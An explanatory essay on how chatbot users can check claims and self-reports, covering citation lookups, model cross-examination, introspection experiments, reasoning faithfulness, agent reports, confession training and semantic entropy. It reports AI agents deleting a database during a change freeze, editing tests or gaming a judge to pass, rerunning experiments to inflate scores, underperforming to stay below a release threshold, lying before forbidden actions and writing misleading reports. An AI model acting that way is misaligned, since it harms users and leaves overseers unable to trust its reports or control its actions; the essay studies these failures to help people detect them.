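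Few arguments are as self-contained as a multiplication. Yudkowsky concedes that an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to argue that a deadline was paused may get several true premises and no mention of the ruling that defeats the argument. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Another commenter pointed out in 2024 that people who listen to cranks tend to overestimate how much of a technical argument they can follow, and that a partial check can miss a fatal flaw. If an argument needs ten steps and a chatbot has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. A user who checks only the three easiest steps can miss an error in the other seven.

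### A detail the user can look up

A page number, a docket number or a date is useful because it points to a record outside the conversation. It can be useful even if the chatbot is unreliable, provided the user looks up the record.

Suppose a chatbot tells a student that Goldman considers quick, smooth answers a poor guide to expertise, and she thinks this is 80% likely to be right. She asks "Are you sure?", and the chatbot replies that it has double-checked and that the point is well known. If it replies this way for 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones, the probability rises from 80% to 81%. She then asks for the page, and it answers "page 95".

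Goldman's article runs from page 85 to page 110, so a random guess at the page would have had a 1 in 26 chance of being right. On page 95 she finds his statement that "quickness and smoothness are problematic indicators of informational mastery", which confirms the citation. She also learns from the surrounding lines that Goldman does count quickness and smoothness as a sign of expertise, though a tenuous one, which the chatbot had omitted.

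Both replies came from the same model in the same conversation, and it might have guessed both. She couldn't check the reassurance, but she could open the article to page 95. Once she had read the passage, she no longer needed to trust the chatbot about what Goldman wrote.

If page 95 had been about something else, she would have learned less, because Goldman might have made the point on another page. Suppose the chatbot names the right page for 60% of its true claims about articles. A wrong page then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and lowers the probability that the claim is true from 0.80 to about 0.62. She would have to search the other 25 pages to be sure.

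Failed lookups are often ambiguous in this way. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes an analysis in which a researcher named Ansari sorted 100 fabricated citations by hand. Of these, 66% were complete inventions, but 27% were real references with some details corrupted, so a search for the exact citation might fail even though the source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that a claim can also be true when its citation is fake. A failed lookup is therefore better evidence against the citation than against the claim it was meant to support.

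A successful lookup can mislead too, if the user stops at finding that the source exists. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, had models answer difficult questions about law, medicine, research and coding, with another model supplying two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside coding, the models had to cite sources for their claims, and an automated judge tried to read the sources in full. These are the failure rates on the research questions:

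| Model | Source missing or wrong | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7% | 30% |

Web search removed most bad references but left many claims that the cited source did not support. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual questions for testing models, but said the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper actually requires answers that do not change over time. A user who confirmed only that the paper exists would have accepted the claim. Asking for a page or an exact quotation is therefore better than asking for a title, because it gives the user a passage to compare with the claim.

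### A contradiction between replies

If two replies contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, so their probabilities of being true can't add up to more than 1. This holds even when the same weights and transcript produced both.

Consistency supports no such conclusion. Two replies can agree because both are right, because the model learned the same mistake from several texts, or because the second reply copied the first. How much evidence consistency provides depends on how often questioning exposes false claims. Let c be the share of false claims that lead to a contradiction, and f the share of true claims that do. The likelihood ratio for a claim that survives questioning is then

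(1 − f) / (1 − c)

Since f can't be negative, this ratio is at most 1/(1 − c). If questioning catches 70% of false claims, the claims that pass have a ratio of at most 3.3. To match the legal database's ratio of 49 in the earlier example, questioning would have to catch at least 98% of false claims.

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had models suggest computer-science books and articles, then asked who wrote each one, three times in separate sessions. The models often named different authors each time for a work that did not exist. But GPT-4 was consistently wrong about one book it had invented, *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, naming Hillier and Lieberman as its authors in all three sessions. Hillier and Lieberman did write a book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, and the invented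 title was close enough to theirs to prompt the same names every time.

Within single conversations, Fan and colleagues found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in models' first replies reappeared in later ones.

A contradiction doesn't prove the original claim false, because the mistake may be in the answer to a side question. Some contradictions are only apparent, as when a chatbot gives two populations for a city and only one includes the suburbs. Even a real contradiction doesn't show that the model lied, since it can come from an ordinary mistake. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors for language models, counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false.

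### When one model cross-examines another

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, automated the search for contradictions. One model, the *examinee*, answers a factual question and phrases its answer as a claim. Another, the *examiner*, questions it and decides whether the claim is true, without consulting any outside source. The examiner can be the same model with different instructions. The method has three stages:

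1. **Setup.** The examiner receives the claim and writes questions to test it. The software gives these to the examinee one at a time.
2. **Follow-up.** The examiner reads the answers and states whether it has more questions. If so, it writes them and the examinee answers. This continues until the examiner has no more questions or reaches a limit of five turns.
3. **Verdict.** The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect. The researchers count an unclear verdict as a rejection.

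In one case the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. The examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, who Zeus's wife was, whether Hera had any connection with marriage, and whether other gods did. The examinee then named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and described Hera as a goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. After one more question about Hymenaeus, the examiner rejected the claim.

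The researchers tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and the small open model LLaMA-7B as examinees, using 1,000 questions from each of four collections. For comparison, they asked each model whether it was sure of its claims. The table gives the results with GPT-3 in both roles. The likelihood ratios follow from the published error-detection figures and GPT-3's accuracy on each collection.

| Questions | Answers right at first | Errors caught by "Are you sure?" | Errors caught by cross-examination | Ratio if GPT-3 says it is sure | Ratio if the claim survives cross-examination |
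|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 80% | 18% | 70% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| TriviaQA | 74% | 20% | 65% | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 21% | 67% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| PopQA | 44% | 23% | 69% | 1.2 | 2.3 |

On TriviaQA, the probability that GPT-3's answer was right rose from 0.74 to 0.78 when GPT-3 said it was sure, and to 0.89 when the answer survived cross-examination, a real gain from questioning alone. On LAMA and TriviaQA, a rejection was also strong evidence of an error, because the examiner was at least 12 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. On the other two collections it was only about 2.4 times as likely, because it also rejected more than a quarter of the right answers.

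It is less clear how much the follow-up stage contributed. Cohen and colleagues report that leaving it out lowered the F1 score on Natural Questions from 78.0 to 68.3. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that were justified. But the 78.0 comes from taking the majority verdict of three cross-examinations. A single cross-examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, almost the same as the version without them.

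The researchers also had the models make up false claims on purpose. When GPT-3 was the examiner, it rejected 98% of its deliberate falsehoods about TriviaQA questions, compared with 65% of its genuine errors. On LAMA the two rates were similar. Some of the deliberate falsehoods were easy to spot, such as ChatGPT's claim that Fontenay is "located in the beautiful country of Antarctica". A genuine error is more likely to fit with the other things the model gets wrong.

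The researchers read 96 of the cross-examinations. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given false answers during questioning. Such mistakes also counted against true claims, appearing in 45% of the cases where the examiner wrongly rejected one.

One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, or corners. When the examiner asked how many it has, the examinee again answered eight, with three edges meeting at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. The examinee's answers were consistent with each other because they both fit a cube.

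A user who knew a little geometry could still have exposed the mistake. Eight vertices with three edges each would make 12 edges, because each edge joins two vertices. An octahedron has eight faces, and Euler's formula requires that vertices minus edges plus faces equal 2 for any convex polyhedron, but 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. The formula and the number of faces come from outside the model's answers, so the user can use them to catch an error that the answers share.

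Later work suggests that the extra written reasoning may explain part of the gain. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 58.2% of its own hallucinations when it reasoned step by step and 21.9% when it did not. These figures are roughly similar to the rates for cross-examination and "Are you sure?", though the 2025 experiment used a single question and no examiner.

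Writing good questions is also difficult. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes follow-up questions from a model's explanation of its answer. In one case, a model explained that a Jewish guest at a charity dinner was donating items to an auction, but concluded that the person "giving" was a Sikh guest who was handing out flyers. A good follow-up asks whether donating items means giving them, because a "yes" conflicts with the model's answer. In a small test based on 20 starting questions, only 45% of attempts by the best systems produced a question that could reveal a contradiction and had the correct expected answer.

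In *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026), Deng, Fang and colleagues looked for instability over longer conversations. They continued each conversation to 20 turns and used a probe of the model's internal activity to score every reply for likely error. They then measured the sharpest jump in the scores:

max |S(k+1) − 2S(k) + S(k−1)|

where S(k) is the score at turn k. Scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 in succession give a jump of 1.1, while a steady series gives 0. In the main tests on one Llama model, conversations that began with a wrong answer had jumps more than twice as large, on average, as those that began with a right one. Across four open models of 3 to 14 billion weights, the measure ranked wrong answers above right ones with a score of 0.75 to 0.79 (0.5 is chance). The models' stated confidence scored 0.50 to 0.55. So a long conversation can contain useful evidence about the first answer,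 but ordinary users can't see the probe's scores, and few would ask 19 follow-up questions.

### Questions whose answers the user already knows

A user who can't check a claim can still check the chatbot on similar questions. Goldman thinks that a track record may be a layperson's best evidence about an expert. To show how a layperson can judge one, he uses the prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can assess it today, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. Someone whose predictions keep coming true probably knows something that other people don't.

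A chatbot user can ask right away about things they have already confirmed, as long as the question doesn't reveal the answer.

The result of a test question is evidence about the chatbot's reliability, and only indirectly about the claim. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be a good source, right 95% of the time, or a poor one, right 60% of the time. A right answer is about 1.6 times as likely to come from a good source as from a poor one (0.95/0.60), while a wrong answer is eight times as likely to come from a poor source (0.40/0.05). It would therefore take five right answers to outweigh one wrong one, assuming that the questions are equally difficult and the errors are independent.

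Testing a model with questions whose answers the user already knows works only if those questions resemble the claim in doubt, and they often don't. People tend to know the answers to questions about famous cases and major events, which appear many times in a model's training data, while the claims they need to check are more obscure.

Trick questions about things that don't exist can also make a model seem more reliable than it is. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about invented artworks and research papers and about real but little-known ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the item was invented and to guess wrongly when it was real. The researchers suggest that a model's training data usually contains some trace of a real item, enough to prompt a guess but not enough to get it right. So a chatbot that refuses to describe a fake court case may still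 invent the holding of a minor real one. A lawyer would get a fairer test by asking about several minor decisions they have read.

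## Asking a model to explain its own actions

People ask a chatbot why it recommended one contractor over another, whether it ran the tests it mentions, or whether it can restore a deleted file. Only the chatbot seems able to answer these questions, because nobody else took part in writing its response.

A model's explanation of its own actions may rest on a *record* that software made at the time, such as a list of the commands that ran. It may be a *reconstruction*, which the model works out from the transcript as any other reader could. Or it may come from *introspection*, meaning that the internal state the model describes caused the description. "I searched two databases before answering" reads the same in all three cases, and also when the model has made it up.

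### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code from instructions in plain English. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted running unauthorised commands, said it had panicked when queries came back empty, and called the episode "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, which reports both claims and adds,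 "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Most of the story comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

The agent made several kinds of statement in the same confessional tone, and each needs different evidence.

| What the agent told Lemkin | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the database | The database itself and the log of commands |
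| It had panicked | Measurements of the model's internal activity, which nobody has reported |
| A rollback could not restore the data | Replit's documentation, or running the rollback |

The agent was right about the deletion but wrong about the rollback. Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The Stack quotes what appears to be that documentation, which describes a rollback as including "any database changes". In many development tools, reverting code leaves the database unchanged, so the agent's answer may have been a reasonable guess about software in general that was wrong for Replit.

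The rollback showed Lemkin that the agent was wrong. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent and found out that way. A challenge might have made it change its answer, but if the relevant facts were missing from both its weights and its input, the second answer would have been another guess.

### Apologies for advice never given

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, tested how ChatGPT responds when there is no action to explain. In new conversations with no history, she complained about advice from earlier conversations that had never taken place. When she wrote that ChatGPT had urged her startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive, it apologised and explained that it had given too much weight to "superficial traits". It also apologised for telling her to trade a cow for three beans, and for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park. It said a fleet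 of robotic ducks was already leading the dinosaurs away.

ChatGPT may have been playing along with an obvious joke in those cases. It can't have been doing so when Shane complained, quite plausibly, that it had told her to plant radishes too late. It replied that it had used generic timing that suits frost-sensitive crops such as tomatoes. That is a sensible account of how someone might get radishes wrong, but it describes reasoning that never happened. If ChatGPT apologises as readily for advice it never gave as for advice it did give, the apology has a likelihood ratio of 1 on the question of whether it gave the advice. (Shane's post describes successes and gives no rate.)

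She concludes that every apology or piece of "self-reflection" from a chatbot is meaningless. Her test doesn't support a claim that broad, because her conversations contained no earlier advice for the model to read. When the advice is in the transcript, a model can reread it and identify a real flaw, and that part of its reply is useful. The Replit agent's admission that it ran unauthorised commands may have been based on a transcript of those commands, but its account of panicking could have been improvised, like the one about radishes.

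Shane also phrased the questions as if the disputed event had happened. "Why did you tell me to plant late?" invites an explanation, whereas "Quote the message in which you told me when to plant" asks for something the user can find by scrolling up.

### Could a model know something about itself that a reader cannot?

In *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* (One Useful Thing), written before ChatGPT could search the web, Ethan Mollick argued that a model's explanations of its own actions are always invented. He had asked a chatbot to give fantasy characters chess ratings and then explain the ratings. The explanations sounded reasonable, but he thought they had nothing to do with how the model had produced the numbers. He wrote that the system "has no way of explaining its decisions".

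Researchers test that claim by comparing a model's reports about itself with an outsider's. Philosophers say that people have *privileged access* to states such as hunger because they can know about them without watching their own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a case that only resembles this. A model could correctly report the temperature setting with which it had just written a sentence, but a different model could infer the temperature equally well from the prompt and the sentence, so the self-report added nothing to what the text already showed.

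Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found an early sign that a model's predictions about itself may draw on more than its observed behaviour. They trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first one's behaviour. The model predicting itself was more accurate, even when the other model was generally stronger. Llama 3 70B beat GPT-4o by 17 percentage points at predicting Llama's answers.

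That result gives limited support to everyday questioning. Before this training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as always guessing their most common answer would. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new tasks from 33% to 49%, but the method failed for longer outputs such as stories. The models were also predicting what they would do, which is easier to check than why they had done it.

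Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for the same advantage in 21 open models without special training. Song found no evidence that a model's answers about whether a sentence was grammatical reflected its own probabilities better than they reflected a nearly identical model's. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access "mixed".

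### Planting a concept inside a model

To check an introspective report, a researcher has to know what the internal state was. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first released in 2025, solved this by creating the state. Lindsey recorded a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, as it processed a request about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that stood for dust. He then added that pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

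Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings. In 100 trials with no injection, neither it nor Anthropic's other released models reported one. That result is consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3%. Even at that rate, a correct report would be more than six times as likely as a false alarm. The absence of a report is much weaker evidence that there was no injection, because the model missed most injections.

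The results depended heavily on the question. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, which is closer to what a user might type, and only 2 of 50 replies under injection suggested introspection.

In another experiment relevant to follow-up questions, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's previous reply as though the model had written it. On the next turn, Opus 4.1 described the word as an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the activations from just before that reply, the model described the word as intended. Contrary to Mollick's view, the model's account of its earlier answer therefore depended partly on internal activity, which a reader of the transcript could not see. The account was also easy to make false, since Lindsey had typed the word that the model described as intended.

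He warns that the rest of such replies may be embellishment. Replications in open models support this. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large models.

| Model | Injections noticed, at the best layer | Concept named correctly, at the best layer | False alarms with no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
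| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the real concept was. Some of its detections were doubtful too. At many layers, an injection made it just as likely to say that a different model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where the effect seemed real, 29% of its coherent replies reported feeling as though it had hands.

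Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is odd and then guess what it is. They compare this with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, which drew on experiments where people confidently attributed their choices to reasons that had not caused them.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel doubt that the detection is introspection. They added trials in which they pushed a model towards a concept through the prompt, without changing its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even when instructed to tell the two cases apart. The models may have been reporting any unusual state, whatever its source. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models, whose activations are not public. The ability also varies with the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026),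 giving Llama-70B a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75% to 38%, while a similar document helped a Qwen model.

A user who asks "Why did you recommend this one?" is asking the model to describe an internal process, and these reports are least reliable about the content of such processes. The experiments make it reasonable to recheck an answer when the model reports that something was off about it, but they give little support for the explanation that follows.

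### Whether written reasoning reveals what influenced an answer

Some products display the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Since this text comes first, it ought to be a better guide to how the model reached its answer than an explanation the user requests afterwards. Researchers call the reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.

A common test uses planted hints. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the model mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) used this test to compare the reasoning with the visible answer.

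| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Answer acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

Someone who read only these models' answers would almost never learn about the hint. The reasoning revealed it far more often, although *Lie to Me* finds that the reasoning's faithfulness varies widely between models and falls when the hint applies social pressure.

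*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to scoring faithfulness by whether the reasoning mentions a hint. Reasoning can set out steps that really led to the answer and still leave out the hint that prompted them. It can also mention the hint only in a final comparison, after the answer was already settled. The objection is fair, and it means that a missing hint doesn't make all the reasoning false. But a user who wants to know whether a remark about the professor swayed the model still can't rely on the reasoning to find out, because it may omit that influence.

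### When agents report on their own work

AI agents usually finish a task with a report, and many users read nothing else. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven models on small programming tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. An agent could pass every test only by editing the tests or by writing code that broke the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did either and reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 attempts, while the other models often cheated.

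| Model | Cheated (of 120) | Reasoning recognised the conflict | Report explained it clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 84% |

(The last two columns come from two AI judges, one of which was GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The percentages are shares of the attempts in which a model cheated.)

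In one attempt, GPT-5.6 considered a trick for a temperature converter and wrote in its reasoning that the trick "feels like cheating". It reported that all five tests passed, which was true, and that the code preserved the test suite's "calibration expectation", which was misleading because the "expectation" was a known error.

Asking beforehand would not have helped either. GPT-5.6 had turned down the shortcut in all 200 workplace dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it. When told to imagine human impulses, it had refused mostly on moral grounds.

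Outright false reports are common in some models and rare in others. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined agents that broke a rule after being left to persist with a task. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed to have complied in 12 of 20 cases, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. The pattern was nearly reversed in *The Agent Knew* (2026), which examined agents that took a forbidden action after reading the fact that made it forbidden. Gemma-4's reports were false 5% of the time and Qwen3.8's 46%. The model versions and tasks may differ between the papers, but a model's honesty in one setting is evidently a poor guide to its honesty in another.

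Epoch AI, a research group, found the same problem in longer tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get higher scores by luck, and the transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate their results. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 left them out of its own.

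Both write-ups also overstated how original the methods were. GPT-6 Astra based its attempt on the human method, which it had probably seen in training, and didn't say so, although it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate. They add that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reader therefore could not have found the problem by checking each sentence, and the researchers had to go through the underlying work.

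However, nobody had asked these agents a direct question. An agent can more easily leave out a rerun when told "Write up your results" than when asked "Did you rerun any experiment to get a better score?"

### Rewarding confession separately

Late in 2025, OpenAI published a way of training models to answer questions about their own actions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and adds new results. After the model has answered, a system message asks for a *confession*, which lists what a good answer should have done, states whether the answer did it, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and get more for admitting that it cheated.

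If bad answers can fool a judge, false confessions might too. Barak and colleagues reply that confessing honestly is usually easier than maintaining a lie. Even if a false confession fools the judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. A model that rigged a test can support its confession by showing how it did so.

One experiment trained a model to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, with answers scored by a weak judge that counted words badly. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at catching wrong answers as training went on. The same judge also scored the model's confessions about its answers, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In one confession, the model wrote that a sentence it had labelled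 "(12)" did not seem to have 12 words.

A follow-up question can become more informative when training rewards the answer separately. In tests unlike the training tasks, confession training made models more likely to name their bad behaviour as a failure, while their confessions changed little when they had done nothing wrong. This combination raises the likelihood ratio. But the models already confessed fairly well before this training, and the tests gave them no particular reason to hide anything, so the gains may have come as much from more thorough confessions as from more honest ones.

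Barak and colleagues report that a confession is more likely to fail when the model was confused than when it broke a rule on purpose. This is a serious limit for someone checking a fact, because a model that learned a false date in training may have nothing to confess, whereas one that rigged a word count can have information about what it did. The judge doesn't have the correct answers either, so a convincing but wrong confession can still earn the reward.

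Results also worsened on one test, in which models had a reason to fail on purpose because a score above 50% would stop their release. Most of the missed cases were borderline, in that the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit.

Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may be well placed to confess because it can draw on its own earlier activations. They have not yet tested whether it confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's, so a good confession could be a careful reconstruction from the transcript. In several of their tests, a monitor that read the model's reasoning was better at detecting whether a hint had influenced an answer than one that read its confession. A confession also covers only the questions included in its format.

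In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) studied something closer to an ordinary follow-up question. They trained models to admit, when asked, that they had given false answers to some factual questions. The effect carried over to other situations, and the models became more likely to reveal hidden objectives when questioned, even when instructed to conceal them. Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) found that the training also made models give more wrong answers to similar factual questions, so a user may gain little from the more honest follow-up answers.

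### Testing a self-report

An agent's actions are the easiest part of its account to check, because software outside the model can log every command. Ozer and Nti identified cheating by restoring the original tests and running the agents' code against them, rather than relying on the agents' reports. *The Agent Knew* found that customer service agents lied to the customer before 26% of 227 forbidden changes and none of 667 permitted ones. These false statements would have made the change permissible if true. For example, an agent might say that a booking was less than 24 hours old, which the booking system's timestamp would disprove without further questions to the agent.

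A log is useful only if the agent can't write to it. Ozer and Nti cite an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The investigation found fake tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts.

Logs rarely show why a model did something. An ordinary user can best find out by removing the suspected cause and asking again. Suppose a user mentions that their boss likes a certain supplier, and the model then recommends that supplier. The user can ask the same question several times in new conversations, leaving out the remark about the boss. If the recommendation usually changes, the remark probably mattered, regardless of the model's own explanation. A single repeat proves little, because answers vary even when the prompt is the same.

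Researchers with access to a model's activations can also plant a state and check whether the model's report follows it, as Lindsey did, or train a probe to read a state and compare the probe's output with the report. *The Agent Knew* reports that internal states can forecast unauthorised actions. But these methods are also fallible. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold. It would be right nearly every time without representing anything about the model's state. Tran's probe drifted towards whichever answer the model had settled on. When a probe and a self-report disagree, researchers still need to change the state and observe whether and how the model's behaviour changes before they can tell which to believe.

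## Agreement among repeated answers from one model

A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and that variation can be evidence. In *resampling*, a user sends a model the same question many times, say twenty, each time in a fresh session, and compares the replies. The model never receives its earlier replies, so it can't copy or defend them. But the replies still aren't independent, because the same weights produce them all. Barnett's chicken-sexers had the same problem because they shared a method, even though they never met.

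Researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly for two purposes. *Majority voting* picks an answer, while *consistency-based error detection* estimates how far to trust one. If ten replies split four, three and three, majority voting returns the answer given four times, just as it would if all ten had agreed. Error detection would rate that answer as much less reliable when the replies are split.

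### Voting for the most common answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the voting method, which they named *self-consistency*. It has three steps:

1. Prompt the model with worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before answering.
2. Sample many replies to the question. Wang and colleagues drew 40.
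3. Ignore the reasoning, count the final answers, and return the most common one.

With Google's PaLM-540B, voting among repeated answers raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. On one set of commonsense questions, accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. The method relies on wrong answers differing from each other. Several lines of reasoning can lead to the right total, but an arithmetic mistake could produce almost any number, so two replies with such mistakes will seldom match.

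When a model's wrong answers are scattered, the right answer can be the most common one even if it appears in well under half the attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition maths problems. The model got more than half its attempts right on only 20% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on 45%.

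At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, so on nearly half of them the model produced the correct answer but the vote selected a different one. Drawing more samples would not have fixed this, because a larger sample only makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, even when that answer is wrong. The vote had mostly settled after about 64 attempts.

### Measuring how much the answers vary

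Voting suits questions with short, fixed answers. A biography has no single final answer to count, so Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compared the text sentence by sentence. The best version of their method works like this:

1. Generate the passage to be checked.
2. Sample 20 more passages from the same prompt.
3. For each sentence in the original, ask a language model whether each new passage supports it. A "yes" scores 0, a "no" scores 1, and anything else scores 0.5.
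4. Average the 20 scores. A high average suggests that the model invented the sentence.

The SelfCheckGPT paper tested its method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, in which human annotators had found something false in 73% of the sentences. On a measure of how well a method ranks false sentences above true ones, a random order would score 73 and SelfCheckGPT scored 93.

The researchers also replaced the model's 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The score for finding false sentences barely changed, but the score on a harder task, finding the badly wrong sentences in passages that were not wholly invented, rose from 53 to 65. Ranking the sentences at random would score 30 on that task.

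Wording is a nuisance for any method of this kind, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with it by measuring variation in meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten in their main experiments.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
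3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

If p_k is the share of the answers in group k, the *semantic entropy* is

SE = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

(This is the simpler of their two versions. The other weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it, which most users can't see.) Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with five, three and two answers each. Then

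SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 ≈ 1.03

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms. Ten answers would give 2.30 nats, the maximum, if they all had different meanings, and −1 × ln 1, or zero, if they all had the same meaning.

One test question was what the STARD10 protein does. Llama 2 linked it to cell growth, then to cell movement, then to the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, and then to the breakdown of fats. The last answer is the closest, since the protein carries fats.

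Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy ranked right answers above wrong ones with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 0.69. In a separate test on 150 claims from biographies by GPT-4, semantic entropy also did better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. So the variation in a model's answers can provide information about its errors that is missing from the model's own assessment.

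The grouping step can go wrong. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

### Errors that repeat

All these methods are meant to detect *unstable errors*, wrong answers that vary when the question is repeated. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors *confabulations* and give the example of a model naming the target of a cancer drug correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. A *systematic error* is a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. If a model learned the wrong date for a treaty and gives it ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for the right date.

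Farquhar and colleagues write that their method does not guarantee factuality. Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American, for *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?*, that the method "only covers one little corner of this space". Its coverage depends on how many of a model's errors change when the question is asked again.

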